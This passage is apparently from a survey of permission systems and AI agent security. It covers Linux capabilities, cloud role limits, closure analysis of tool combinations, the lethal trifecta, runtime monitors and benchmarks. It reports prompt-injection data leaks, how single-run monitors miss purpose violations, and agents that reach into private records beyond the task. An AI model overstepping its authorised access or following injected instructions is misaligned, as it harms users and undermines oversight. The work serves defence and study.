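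Bell and McLean agree on the technical facts but disagree about what the definition is for. Bell is right that one example does not show that every state-based definition must fail. If the state also recorded each object's original label, for instance, the definition could exclude System Z. But McLean's practical worry seems justified, because people did treat the definition as a test of whether a system was secure. According to McLean, the US Defense Department all but required a model of this type in its 1983 evaluation criteria, and claimed that verifying a design against it could effectively protect classified information.

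Strong tranquility closes the gap but prevents anything from ever being declassified. Weak tranquility is more useful, but its protection depends on who may request a change and whether someone else can get them to request it, as the Tymshare user did with the compiler. Designers face the same choice with an agent that can reclassify the data it handles.

### Linux rights that lead back to full control

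On a traditional Unix system, programs run as root, the administrator account, bypass all of the kernel's permission checks. Since version 2.2, Linux has divided root's power into separate units called capabilities. Unlike Hardy's capabilities, these allow a type of operation, such as setting the clock or ignoring file permissions, and do not refer to a particular resource. According to the Linux manual page *capabilities(7)*, the goal is for a compromised program with one or more capabilities to be able to do less damage than it could as root.

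In January 2011 the security developer Brad Spengler argued that 20 of the 35 Linux capabilities then in existence could lead to full root privileges, as the Linux news site LWN reported in *Spengler* (2011). He tried to separate routes that work generally from those that depend on the situation. The kernel checks whether a program may perform an operation, but some operations change things that fully privileged programs rely on, so permission to perform one of them can give a program far more power than intended.

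Readers on LWN objected that the argument assumed an attacker with complete control of the program. Many bugs give an attacker much less, such as the ability to make a program write to one wrong file. If the program runs as root, that write may be enough to take over the machine. If it holds only an unrelated capability, ordinary file permissions may stop the write. Some of Spengler's routes also required waiting for an administrator to type a password. Another reader replied that the wait makes little difference to a patient attacker, and that capabilities were supposed to limit the damage after a full compromise. Dividing root's power helps against accidents and partial failures even when it doesn't stop an attacker who controls the program.

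*CAP_SYS_ADMIN* (Kerrisk, 2012) describes a second problem, which is that one Linux capability had become so broad that Kerrisk considered it "the new root". When kernel developers add a privileged feature, they must choose a capability to control it. Each developer probably made a sensible choice, but they had little guidance, nobody coordinated the choices, and CAP_SYS_ADMIN had an inviting name. In Linux 3.2, it accounted for 451 of the 1,167 uses of capabilities in the source code. Excluding device drivers and processor types other than x86, its share had risen from 16% in Linux 2.2 to about 30%. In 2019, Kerrisk reported in LWN's comments that its share of all uses had grown from 38% to just over 45%.

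The Linux man-pages now also advise developers to avoid CAP_SYS_ADMIN if they possibly can, and the Linux kernel documentation calls it "already overly-general". Developers have since created narrower capabilities for some of its powers, including one for performance monitoring in Linux 5.8. But CAP_SYS_ADMIN still allows performance monitoring, an arrangement Kerrisk had suggested so that old programs would keep working. Each split therefore helps only the programs that switch to the narrower capability.

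Splitting root's power into ever smaller capabilities has drawbacks too. Linux man-pages advise against single-use capabilities, because a long list is hard to manage and the current format has room for only 64. A smaller capability also doesn't help if it is still equivalent to root. One reader of Kerrisk's article remarked that forty such capabilities are no better than one. The same reader pointed out that the right to write to a read-only disk is useless to an attacker unless the attacker also has a right that can switch the hardware to writable.

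Linux also gives each process a bounding set, which restricts the capabilities it can gain from the files it runs. A process can remove a capability from this set but can never put it back. But a process may also have a separate list of capabilities that it can carry over when it starts another program. If a capability remains on that list, the process can regain it by running a file marked to allow it. An administrator who wants to remove a capability for good must therefore remove it from both the set and the list.

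### Cloud permissions that edit permissions

Large organisations rarely have one administrator set every permission. They let team leaders or developers create roles, and someone who can create a role could give it unlimited permissions. Kubernetes and Amazon Web Services (AWS) limit this in different ways.

According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, a user may create or change a role only if they already hold every permission in it at the same scope. The scope is either the whole cluster of machines or one namespace, a named section of the cluster. A similar rule covers binding, which means giving a role to someone. But a user with the "escalate" right may write roles containing permissions they lack, and a user with the "bind" right may give out such roles. Kubernetes enforces both rules where requests enter the system, so they apply even if an organisation uses a different method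 for its other permission checks.

If H(u, s) is the set of permissions that user u holds at scope s, then u may write a role R at that scope only if R ⊆ H(u, s). If nobody in a group of users has the two special rights, the roles they write and bind can grant only permissions that somebody in the group already had. The group's combined permissions therefore cannot grow by this route, however many steps it takes.

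However, the rule does not stop one member of the group from giving its permissions to another. Suppose the office assistant may read the invoices and create bindings, while the mailer may only send reminders. The assistant can then give the mailer permission to read the invoices, even though the manager wanted the mailer never to see them. The assistant has granted only a permission it already holds, but the mailer can now both read the invoices and send mail.

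The rule also covers only permissions that people hand out through roles. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* describes several rights that give more access than their names suggest. Someone who can start programs in a namespace can run them under any service account there, and so use that account's permissions. One right has the verb "get", which normally means reading, but it also lets its holder run commands, and its use bypasses the audit log. A user who can edit a namespace's labels may be able to switch it to a looser security policy. This last case resembles System Z because the policy still works exactly as written after the label changes.

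Kubernetes recommends using namespaces to separate resources that need different levels of trust, and treating boundaries within a namespace as weak. It also recommends security standards that restrict which programs people can start. Some of the default roles account for indirect access. For example, the read-only "view" role does not allow access to stored secrets, because reading them would reveal the credentials of other accounts.

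The first administrator is a special case because somebody must grant permissions before anyone holds them. Kubernetes handles this with a superuser group whose members bypass every permission check. According to its documentation, deleting role bindings does not remove this access.

AWS limits privilege escalation with a fixed cap called a permissions boundary. *Delegate permission management to developers by using IAM permissions boundaries*, the 2018 announcement, explains that a developer who can manage a role's permissions might attach an administrator policy to it, on purpose or by accident, and gain full access to the account. *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* defines a boundary as a policy that sets the maximum permissions a user or role can receive from the policies attached to it. The user or role can perform only the actions that both its own policies and its boundary allow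 and that neither explicitly denies.

Suppose the manager lets the assistant create roles for helper agents, with a boundary that allows only reading invoices and sending reminders. If the assistant attaches a policy that allows everything, the helper still gets only those two permissions. A boundary grants nothing by itself, so a helper with no policy gets neither permission. Unlike under the Kubernetes rule, the helper's permissions do not depend on the assistant's own, so the manager could let the assistant set up helpers for work it cannot do itself.

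A boundary needs other rules to protect it because, as AWS notes, removing it may increase what a user can do. AWS's sample policies let a developer create a role only if the role carries a specified boundary. They separately deny the right to delete the boundary and the right to modify the policy that defines it. These rules address who can change access, the subject of the later questions in Saltzer and Schroeder's chain about O'Hara. An administrator who sets the boundary but forgets one of the other rules leaves a gap, even though the boundary works as documented. An effect ceiling is a cap on effects instead of rights that nothing an agent does can enlarge.

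Even a well-protected boundary has limits. The intersection covers policies attached to a user or role, but AWS separately handles policies attached to a resource, such as a store of files. A boundary also caps each role individually, so it does not limit how many helpers the assistant creates. Because the boundary in the example includes both reading invoices and sending mail, any helper could be allowed to do both. The manager could prevent that by using one boundary for helpers that read and another for helpers that send.

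## Tools that are safe separately and unsafe together

A manager who gives reading and sending to separate helpers must already know that the two are dangerous together. That is easy to see with two tools, but not with the 52 the office assistant had after a year. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes a fast algorithm for finding dangerous combinations, given a list of rules about which abilities together produce which others, but writing that list is the hard part. Two simpler proposals from 2025 avoid most of that work by specifying one dangerous combination in advance.

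### Computing what a set of tools can reach

In Spera's model, an ability is anything a system can do, such as search for flights or send mail. (Spera calls this a "capability", a word Hardy uses for a kind of reference and Linux uses for a unit of root power.) A rule is a pair (S, T), meaning that a system with every ability in S also gets every ability in T. In Spera's travel example, a system can issue an itinerary if it can book both flights and hotels, but not if it can book only one of them.

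The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is the smallest set C that contains A and also contains T for every rule (S, T) with S ⊆ C. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Computing the closure always finishes because the list of abilities is fixed and a system never loses one, unlike the search for leaks in an access matrix that can keep growing.

Suppose the manager splits the assistant's work among four tools. A reader opens invoices, and an exporter turns text into attachments. A directory looks up suppliers' addresses, and a mailer sends attachments to addresses that another tool supplies. The manager never wants an invoice to leave the office. Three rules describe how the tools fit together:

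1. The reader and the exporter give invoice attachments.
2. The mailer and the directory give outside delivery.
3. Invoice attachments and outside delivery give a leak.

Spera's algorithm keeps a list of abilities it still has to process and a counter for each rule:

```
set each rule's counter to the number of abilities it requires
mark every starting ability as reached and put it on the list
while the list is not empty:
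    take an ability off the list
    for each rule that requires it:
        subtract 1 from that rule's counter
        if the counter is now 0:
            mark each new ability the rule gives as reached
            and put it on the list
```

Starting from all four tools, it runs like this:

| Taken off the list | Counter | Newly reached |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Rule 1: 2 → 1 | |
| Exporter | Rule 1: 1 → 0 | Invoice attachments |
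| Mailer | Rule 2: 2 → 1 | |
| Directory | Rule 2: 1 → 0 | Outside delivery |
| Invoice attachments | Rule 3: 2 → 1 | |
| Outside delivery | Rule 3: 1 → 0 | Leak |
| Leak | | |

The run removes seven items from the list and lowers a counter six times, for a total of 13 steps. With n abilities and m rules that each require at most k abilities, the number of steps grows in proportion to n + mk, so one check stays quick even with thousands of tools.

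The assistant needs all four tools to cause the leak. A reviewer could therefore examine every tool, every pair and every group of three, 14 combinations in all, and correctly approve each one. In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this kind of failure "permission laundering".

### Why two safe sets can have an unsafe union

Spera's central theorem is that safety is non-compositional, meaning that two safe sets of abilities can form an unsafe one when combined. The proof needs only three abilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and one rule, ({u₁, u₂}, {f}). Then:

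- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe.
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe.
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

So proving that each of two agents is safe does not prove that they are safe together, however careful the two proofs are.

A diagram with arrows from one ability to another cannot represent this case, because an arrow from x to y means that x alone is enough to get y. Neither u₁ nor u₂ alone gives f, so the diagram can have no path to f from either one, and therefore none for a system that starts with both. In any such diagram, a combined set reaches only what at least one of its members could already reach alone, so the union of two safe sets is always safe. Spera acknowledges that one could add an artificial point for "u₁ and u₂ together", but that point would require both inputs, which makes it a joint rule.

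A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one member is removed. In the three-ability case, {u₁, u₂} is a minimal unsafe set. Every unsafe set contains at least one, so a manager with a complete list of minimal unsafe sets would know exactly which combinations to avoid.

Spera states that deciding whether a given set is on this list is coNP-complete, which would make it about as hard as the NP-complete problems. But the definition gives a fast test, which computes the closure of the whole set of b abilities and then the closure with each ability left out in turn, for a total of b + 1 closures. If the problem were coNP-complete, this test would imply that P = NP.

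The main difficulty is that there can be very many minimal unsafe sets. Suppose a leak takes 30 steps and either of two tools can do each step. That makes 60 tools and 61 rules, and the algorithm takes 181 steps to find that the full set is unsafe. But there are 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) ways to choose one tool for each step of the leak, and every choice is a minimal unsafe set.

A manager seldom needs the whole list of minimal unsafe sets. To find one in an unsafe set of 52 tools, a program can remove each tool in turn and put it back only if the remaining tools are safe without it. This takes 52 closure computations, and the tools left at the end form a minimal unsafe set. The harness could also compute the closure before each weekly addition. In the assistant's third week, this check would have blocked the mail sender if the harness had a rule that reading invoices and sending mail together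 create a leak, even though the catalogue listed the mail sender as approved.

### Further claims that fail on the same case

Spera also claims that closure gain is submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns. For a system that starts with the abilities in A, the gain f(B) is the number of abilities that acquiring the set B adds to its closure, or |cl(A ∪ B)| − |cl(A)|. If f were submodular, adding a new ability to a set would never increase the gain more than adding it to a smaller set inside that one.

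The three-ability case contradicts this. Starting from nothing, u₁ and u₂ each give a closure of size 1, but together they give one of size 3. Acquiring u₂ first adds one ability, while acquiring it after u₁ adds two. The proof relies on a result about diminishing returns that does not hold for every closure of this kind. Joint rules produce increasing returns, which is also why they make safety non-compositional.

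The error matters because Spera uses the claim to guarantee that a greedy method, which acquires whichever ability adds the most at each step, achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. Suppose a system may acquire two abilities from a set of four. A and B unlock 100 others together but none separately, while C and D each unlock one other. The greedy method picks C and D and gains four abilities, including the two it acquired, which is about 4% of the 102 it could have gained by picking A and B.

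Spera also claims that every safe first step lies in a "near-miss frontier", the set of abilities that would complete a rule with exactly one requirement missing. But an agent with neither u₁ nor u₂ can safely acquire u₁, which is not in the frontier because the only rule is missing two requirements. Any list of safe next steps also goes out of date quickly, because u₁ and u₂ are each safe to add first, but adding one makes the other unsafe.

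The closure algorithm and the central theorem don't depend on any of these claims.

### Joint dependencies in recorded runs

Spera looked for joint dependencies, meaning steps that require two or more abilities together, in 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks for agents that use several tools. At least one appeared in 47.4% of ToolBench runs and 36.5% of TaskBench runs, or 42.6% overall (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%).

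That interval covers sampling error but not labelling errors. TaskBench comes with labels for how its tools depend on one another, but a program inferred the dependencies for ToolBench. Two people labelled a tenth of the runs by hand and agreed well (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Spera acknowledges that the program might still systematically overcount or undercount. Results from two more benchmarks were still pending.

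The 42.6% figure does not measure harm. It would include a travel agent that needs both a flight and a hotel before it can issue an itinerary, and Spera says the data do not show that any safety incident occurred. The figure suggests that a diagram of one-to-one arrows would misdescribe a large share of ordinary multi-tool work. We don't know how many of those joint steps lead to a forbidden outcome, and it could be very few.

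Spera's follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), describes the same data differently. It attributes the 42.6% to sessions of a telecom system with twelve abilities. The earlier paper also reported that a simple planner made errors in 38.2% of runs with joint dependencies, by starting a step before all its requirements were ready. The follow-up presents these errors as cases where two safe sets of abilities combined to reach something forbidden, which would be much more alarming. The earlier account seems more reliable because it names the benchmarks and gives separate figures for each.

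### What the rules must already contain

Spera concedes that the underlying mathematics is old. Logicians already knew that two sets of facts, combined under joint rules, can have consequences that neither set has alone, and security researchers have studied privilege escalation through combined abilities for decades. Spera claims to contribute a precise version of this idea for AI agents.

*Capability Safety as Datalog* translates this problem exactly into Datalog, a language for deriving facts in a database from if-then rules. The three-ability case becomes "if the system has u₁ and has u₂, then it has f", with another rule that marks f as forbidden. The closure is everything Datalog can derive, and a minimal unsafe set is a minimal collection of starting facts from which "forbidden" follows. Existing Datalog methods can update the results when a tool is added or removed without recalculating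 everything, and they can trace which starting facts led to a conclusion.

The equivalence also shows a limit of the model, which is that adding an ability can never make an unsafe set safe. If the manager installs a filter that removes account numbers from outgoing mail, listing the filter as another ability changes nothing, so someone has to rewrite the rules about mail.

Abilities in the closure also never expire. This overstates the risk from a tool the manager has since removed, but it is about right for information. Suppose the assistant reads the invoices in January and saves notes on them, loses the invoice reader in February and gets a mailer in March. It could then mail the notes, but a closure computed from its March tools would miss this leak unless someone had also listed the notes as an ability. The closure also ignores order, so the result is the same whether the assistant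 sends mail before or after it reads the invoices. Policies about order need a monitor that follows the run, such as the composition-aware guard in *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026).

The most serious limitation is that someone must know the rules. A person who can write "reader and mailer give a leak" has already noticed the problem. The algorithm is more useful for long chains like the four-tool example, where each rule describes an ordinary connection and no single rule includes all four tools. Spera leaves open how to learn the rules from recorded runs, and records of normal work may contain few examples of the combinations that matter most.

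Even experts miss ways that data can leak. *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (Willison, 2026) describes a July 2026 case involving the web-fetching tool in Anthropic's Claude. To keep the tool from sending data out, Anthropic let it open only addresses the user had typed, addresses a search had returned, and links on pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul showed that a hostile site could learn private details from which of its links Claude followed. Each fetch was allowed, but the sequence revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then removed the tool's ability to follow links on fetched pages. A closure calculation would have caught this only if someone had already listed following links as a way to send data.

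### Banning one combination in advance

A shorter approach is to name one combination that is nearly always dangerous. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally in one agent. An attacker can use prompt injection to make such an agent fetch private data and send it out. In Spera's notation, this is a single rule with three requirements.

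The rule applies to properties, not individual tools, because one tool can have all three. Willison gives the example of GitHub's Model Context Protocol server, which could read public issues that anyone can write, access private code and publish changes. The protocol also encourages users to combine tools from different sources, and when they do, no single vendor can prevent the combination.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond data theft. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

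- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three requires supervision, such as human approval. Meta gives three ways to fix an email assistant that has all three. It could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to sensitive data, or send new messages only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

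Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, liked the addition of state changes but objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", because an agent with A and C can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter much to its user's security. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". The reply is consistent, but it makes the rule harder to apply, because someone has to decide which systems are sensitive before counting an agent's properties.

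An agent with only B and C can also do harm by mistake. For example, the office assistant could misread a request and mail out the whole invoice folder. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the risks the rule does not cover. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) notes that an agent with all three parts of the trifecta can cause harm just by following its task.

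Saved notes create another gap in a rule that applies per session. An agent might read a web page and save a note about it in one session, then read private files and send mail in the next. Each session seems to have only two properties, but the note brings untrusted text into the second. A harness would need to know where the note came from to count the properties correctly.

Some designs build these bans into the permission system. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) gives an example policy that bars an agent from reading a database if it can also send external email or make web requests. When an agent's permissions would include both, the system removes the external permission. This policy is stricter than a ban on the trifecta because it applies whether or not the agent sees untrusted content.

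*L3M* (2026) keeps the untrusted content away from the main agent instead. A program prompts a temporary subagent, which has no access to files or the network, to judge whether a bug report describes a particular kind of fault. The program turns the reply into "yes", "no" or "unclear", and only that word reaches the main agent. A hostile report can still cause a wrong answer, but its instructions can't reach the main agent. The method works for questions with a few possible answers and would be much less useful for summarising a report.

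Willison considers outward communication the easiest of the three parts to restrict without making an agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which was rolling out to personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits outgoing network requests but does not try to stop hostile instructions from reaching the model.

Supervision, the fallback under the Rule of Two, may protect less than it seems to. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers used its coding agent, and each saw one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. Anthropic calculated that auto mode, in which software makes these decisions, would have blocked 89% of the commands. In a separate evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode.

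These strong results weaken the case for banning the combination outright. But even if the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%, and an attacker can choose the attack and keep trying. In 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, as Willison noted. Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and doubts that any version of auto mode could catch a malicious software package that the agent installs during ordinary setup.

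## Runs in which every action is allowed and the whole is not

A monitor that follows a run can enforce rules about the order of actions and their running totals, which the closure of a tool set does not capture. It can therefore catch many composition failures, but it cannot enforce policies that depend on how an agent would have behaved in other circumstances, because no single run contains that information.

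### What a monitor can enforce by watching one run

A trace is the sequence of steps a system takes, or of states it passes through, in one run. A trace property is a set of traces, and a system has the property if every trace it can produce is in the set. "The assistant never sends mail after reading an invoice" is a trace property, because one can judge each run on its own.

A safety property is a trace property whose violations occur within finitely many steps and cannot be repaired later. Formally, S is a safety property if every trace t outside S has a finite beginning m such that no trace starting with m is in S. For the mail rule, m ends when the assistant sends something after reading an invoice.

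Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, showed that a monitor which watches one run and can stop it enforces only safety properties. Such a monitor must evaluate each run alone, because it has no access to the others. It cannot know what later steps will be, so it has to stop a run whose beginning is unacceptable even if a later step would have corrected the problem. It must also stop every bad run after a finite number of steps. Any policy that meets these conditions is a safety property. "Every supplier eventually gets a reminder" is not one, because at any point in the run the reminder could still be sent later.

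Some safety properties also cannot be enforced by halting the program. For example, a monitor cannot enforce a rule that nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a file this way, because time keeps passing after the program stops.

Schneider described these monitors as simple machines called security automata. The automaton for the mail rule has two states, "nothing read yet" and "invoice read". Reading an invoice moves it to the second state, which has no transition for sending mail, so an attempt to send then stops the run. The rule is easy to write, but it works only if the monitor detects every way of sending a message and the program cannot alter the monitor's state. Schneider warned that some ways of sending may lie deep inside the system.

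If several monitors of this kind watch the same run and any of them can stop it, together they enforce all their policies, because stopping a run never violates a safety property. Permissions combine badly because each one adds to what an agent may do, while a monitor only restricts it.

### Policies about several runs at once

Other policies concern all of a system's possible runs together. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, defined a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces. Each set of traces represents one system by all its possible runs, so a hyperproperty specifies which systems are acceptable, whereas a trace property specifies which individual runs are. A limit on average response time across all runs is a hyperproperty, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

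In another of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, a system splits a secret into k shares, and anyone who has all k can reconstruct it. If each run outputs a different share, no single run reveals the secret, but k runs together do. They call a policy k-safety if at most k finite traces can demonstrate any violation. Ordinary safety properties are the case where k is 1. Many rules about secrets are 2-safety, because testing whether a secret affects an output requires changing the secret and comparing the two outputs.

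Restricting a system can also make it violate a hyperproperty that it satisfied before. Suppose a program unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. If someone removes the first two options, the program always outputs the secret and violates the policy, although narrowing what a program may do usually counts as the cautious choice. K-safety policies don't have this problem, because removing runs cannot create a new set of offending traces.

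Clarkson and Schneider proved that one can check a k-safety policy by running k copies of the system side by side and checking an ordinary safety property of the combination. A tester with a copy of an agent can do this before release, but a monitor attached to the live agent normally has only the current run to check.

### The calendar assistant

In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, published in October 2026, Pandey, Jain and colleagues apply these ideas to agents. They divide the global policy into five parts:

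- Intent: the agent's actions stay within the user's task.
- Purpose: what the agent discloses depends only on information that the stated purpose authorises it to use.
- Provenance: outputs do not derive from untrusted or off-limits sources in forbidden ways.
- Consent: disclosures stay within what the user agreed to, both individually and in total.
- Delegation: the agent uses delegated authority only after confirming that it is still valid.

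A monitor that records enough about a run can check intent, consent, delegation and the simpler kind of provenance rule, but purpose is harder to check. In the paper's main example, a user asks a scheduling assistant to find a time for a team meeting and allows it to share when the user is free. The assistant can read the whole calendar, including why the user is busy at each time. Its proposal is allowed to depend on whether a slot is busy, but not on the reason.

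For a run t, let low(t) be the request and other non-sensitive inputs, hi(t) the sensitive context the agent can read, and obs(t) what it discloses. The function D picks out the part of the context that the purpose authorises, which here is the free or busy status of each slot. The function α picks out the parts of the disclosure that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered, any reason given and the recipient. The purpose condition then covers every pair of runs t and t′:

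If low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

Here are two runs that break it:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| **Request** | Find a meeting time | Find a meeting time |
| **Slots that are free** | Includes 10 and 11 | Includes 10 and 11 |
| **Reason another slot is busy** | Ordinary meeting | Confidential interview |
| **Slot offered** | 10 | 11 |

Each proposal offers a free slot and gives no reason, so neither is wrong by itself. But a colleague who knew the assistant's habits could infer from an offer of slot 11 that the user had an interview.

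Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that judges one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any purpose violations. A run compared with itself has the same inputs and the same disclosures, so a system that could produce only that run would commit no violation. Flagging the run would therefore be a false alarm. This is true of every run, so the monitor can never flag anything.

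The proof is short mainly because a false alarm is defined as any objection to a run that satisfies the condition when taken alone. Suppose the assistant's working notes contained the words "avoid 10, too close to the interview". A guard that objected would be right in the ordinary sense, but its objection would be a false alarm under this definition. The theorem therefore allows guards that catch some violations from clues like this, but rules out a guard that catches violations without ever stopping a run that the policy accepts.

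Language models' choices also vary from run to run, so a different slot might be due to chance. A second theorem in the paper covers this case, assuming that the monitor sees only the request, the authorised view of the calendar and the disclosure. Any single record of this kind could have come from an agent that chose its slot at random or from one that chose it because of the interview. Even comparing many runs gives only statistical evidence.

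A designer who wants to detect purpose violations can accept some false alarms, audit the agent offline on calendars that differ only in the hidden reasons, or use a monitor that compares runs. The designer can also prevent the violations by withholding the unauthorised context. If the part of the agent that writes the proposal receives only the free and busy times, the reasons cannot influence the proposal. This requires an extra execution and loses whatever the hidden context would have contributed. For instance, the assistant could no longer notice that a busy slot is a tentative booking that the user would happily move.

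The theorem also requires the agent to have some choice about what it discloses. If the user told the assistant to list every free slot in a fixed format, the authorised view would determine the right answer, and a monitor could check it in a single run. For a task as simple as scheduling, fixing the answer in this way or withholding the reasons is probably better than comparing runs. Neither would work as well for an agent that has to write a persuasive letter or negotiate a price, where useful answers can vary widely.

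### What model judges and live agents did

Pandey and colleagues asked nine language models to judge pairs of runs like the one above. They used ten scenarios, each repeated three times, for 30 cases per judge. They first showed the judges the steps one at a time, then both runs together.

| What the judge saw | Cases blocked or flagged, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| **Violating pair, one step at a time** | 0 for eight judges, 3 for Kimi-K2.6 |
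| **Harmless control, one step at a time** | 0 for seven judges, 1 for Kimi-K2.6, 2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| **Obvious violation in a single run** | 30 for all nine judges |
| **Violating pair, both runs together** | 30 for eight judges, 17 for Llama-4-Maverick |

Kimi-K2.6's three blocks look like general caution, because they were so few and it also blocked a harmless case. All the judges stopped a plain attempt to forward data to an outsider, so they were not simply permissive. They failed on the pair because a single step does not contain the evidence, and a more capable judge would have had the same difficulty. The last row is less informative than it seems, because the results include no harmless control for the paired view and we don't know how often these models would object to two innocent runs.

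The paper also introduces a program that searches for the shortest sequence, or pair of sequences, in which every step is allowed but the whole breaks the policy. It uses a logic solver and no language model. For purpose violations, it runs two copies of the system side by side, as in Clarkson and Schneider's method. On one small model, finding a shortest failure took at most about 0.07 seconds, even at a depth of twelve steps. Listing all 29,337 failures at depth seven took 118 seconds. A designer usually needs only one example to see that a policy has a gap, so the faster search is more useful. Like Spera's closure algorithm, the program needs someone to describe the tools and the policy accurately first.

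Pandey and colleagues did a similar analysis of six published defences, covering eight kinds of failure. Approving each tool call caught none of them. CaMeL, a defence that separates an agent's plan from the data it reads, caught five. Fides and SAFEFLOW, which track labels on data, caught seven. All six missed the purpose violation. The analysis assumed that each defence had the strongest monitoring its published design could support, and did not involve running it, so a real implementation could do worse. By the theorem, a real implementation could do better on purpose violations only by comparing runs or accepting false alarms.

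Another experiment tested a failure that a monitor can catch within a single run. An agent using Qwen3-30B worked on a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable but the total could exceed what the user had agreed to. With no guard, the agent exceeded the cumulative limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, there were 20 failures, which is statistically indistinguishable from having no guard. With a guard that kept a running total, there were no failures, and the guard blocked nothing in 120 harmless control runs. An agent using Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit in any condition.

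This failure comes from accumulation, and a simple count was enough to stop it. The experiment is good evidence for using guards with a memory, but it does not test the theorem about purpose, because that theorem concerns failures that a count would miss.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed no violations in the paper's audit. It refused an injected request to forward data in all ten trials and stayed within a narrow sharing limit in another ten. In 80 scheduling trials, the hidden reason made no difference to what it disclosed. With samples of this size, true failure rates of up to 26% in the first two tests and 3.7% in the third are still plausible. An early analysis had reported a hidden signal in the scheduling trials, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found that the agent had offered identical slots in both conditions. Their program had counted an incidental difference in wording.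 A monitor that compares runs could make the same mistake if its α includes irrelevant details.

All of these tasks were synthetic, and the formal models were small enough for a computer to check exhaustively. The theorem doesn't depend on the size of the models. The experiments do not measure how often agents commit purpose violations in real work, which depends on the tasks.

### Agents that overstep without an attacker

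In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents exceed a task's limits simply because the extra access looks useful. Their Authorization Drift Benchmark, published that November, has 648 tasks in seven areas of work. Each offers a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email and supplies the contact record the agent needs. A drifting agent also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

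The benchmark defines a boundary B = (D, T, S, H), which covers the data the agent may access, the tools it may use, the scope of the task and how long the agent may continue. An indicator φ(a, B) equals 1 if action a breaks the boundary and 0 otherwise. A run counts as drift if φ equals 1 for at least one action and no attacker caused the violation.

At least one action in every drifting run therefore breaks the boundary by itself, whereas in a composition failure every action passes its check. The benchmark measures overreach within a sequence of steps. The two problems do overlap in practice, because the harness made the manager's mailbox available and a check based only on the list of tools would have allowed the search. A check based on what the task required could have blocked the search without examining any other step.

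Cao and colleagues tested 13 models and found that the ones that completed more tasks also drifted more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five Qwen models completed more than 90% of the tasks and drifted in 43% to 61% of their runs. Llama-4-Maverick drifted in only 3% of runs, but it completed only 27% of the tasks, so its low rate probably reflects inactivity more than restraint. Size alone did not explain the pattern, since the largest Qwen model, with 397 billion parameters, drifted less than one with 35 billion.

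Most of the overreach was avoidable. The researchers gave eight models four attempts each at every task. On 86.18% of the 644 tasks they could analyse, at least one attempt succeeded without drifting. Of the other 89 tasks, 54 were too hard for any model, and models completed the remaining 35 only by drifting. But on average, only 33.7% of the attempts at a task succeeded without drifting.

The drift rates do not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use. Cao and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test and built it to tempt agents into overstepping. Their automated filter accepted a task only if at least two of eight trial runs drifted, and tasks that failed went through revision and sometimes human review. Some tasks are also flawed. When a person audited 20 of the benchmark's tasks, the permitted route worked as intended in 14, and 12 passed every check.

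Claude Sonnet 4.6 drifted in 57% of its runs on this benchmark but committed no violations in the audit by Pandey and colleagues. The audit set narrow limits and gave the model a few kinds of opportunity to break them, while the benchmark left the limits to professional common sense and made extra data look helpful. A good record on the first kind of test is evidently a poor guide to how a model will behave on the second.

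Cao and colleagues tried a harness that separates planning from execution. For one of the Qwen models, it reduced drift from 61% to 8% of runs, but success among the runs that stayed within bounds fell from 94% to 23%. Agents collected too much data mainly in the first half of a run, and they expanded the task or carried on too long mainly in the second, so Cao and colleagues suggest limiting early data gathering and checking later whether the task is already complete.

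### Labels that follow the data

Many harmful sequences involve moving data from one place to another, so a monitor can track the data without having to anticipate every order of steps. Information-flow control does this by attaching a label to each piece of data and combining the labels when data mix. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Fides, developed at Microsoft.

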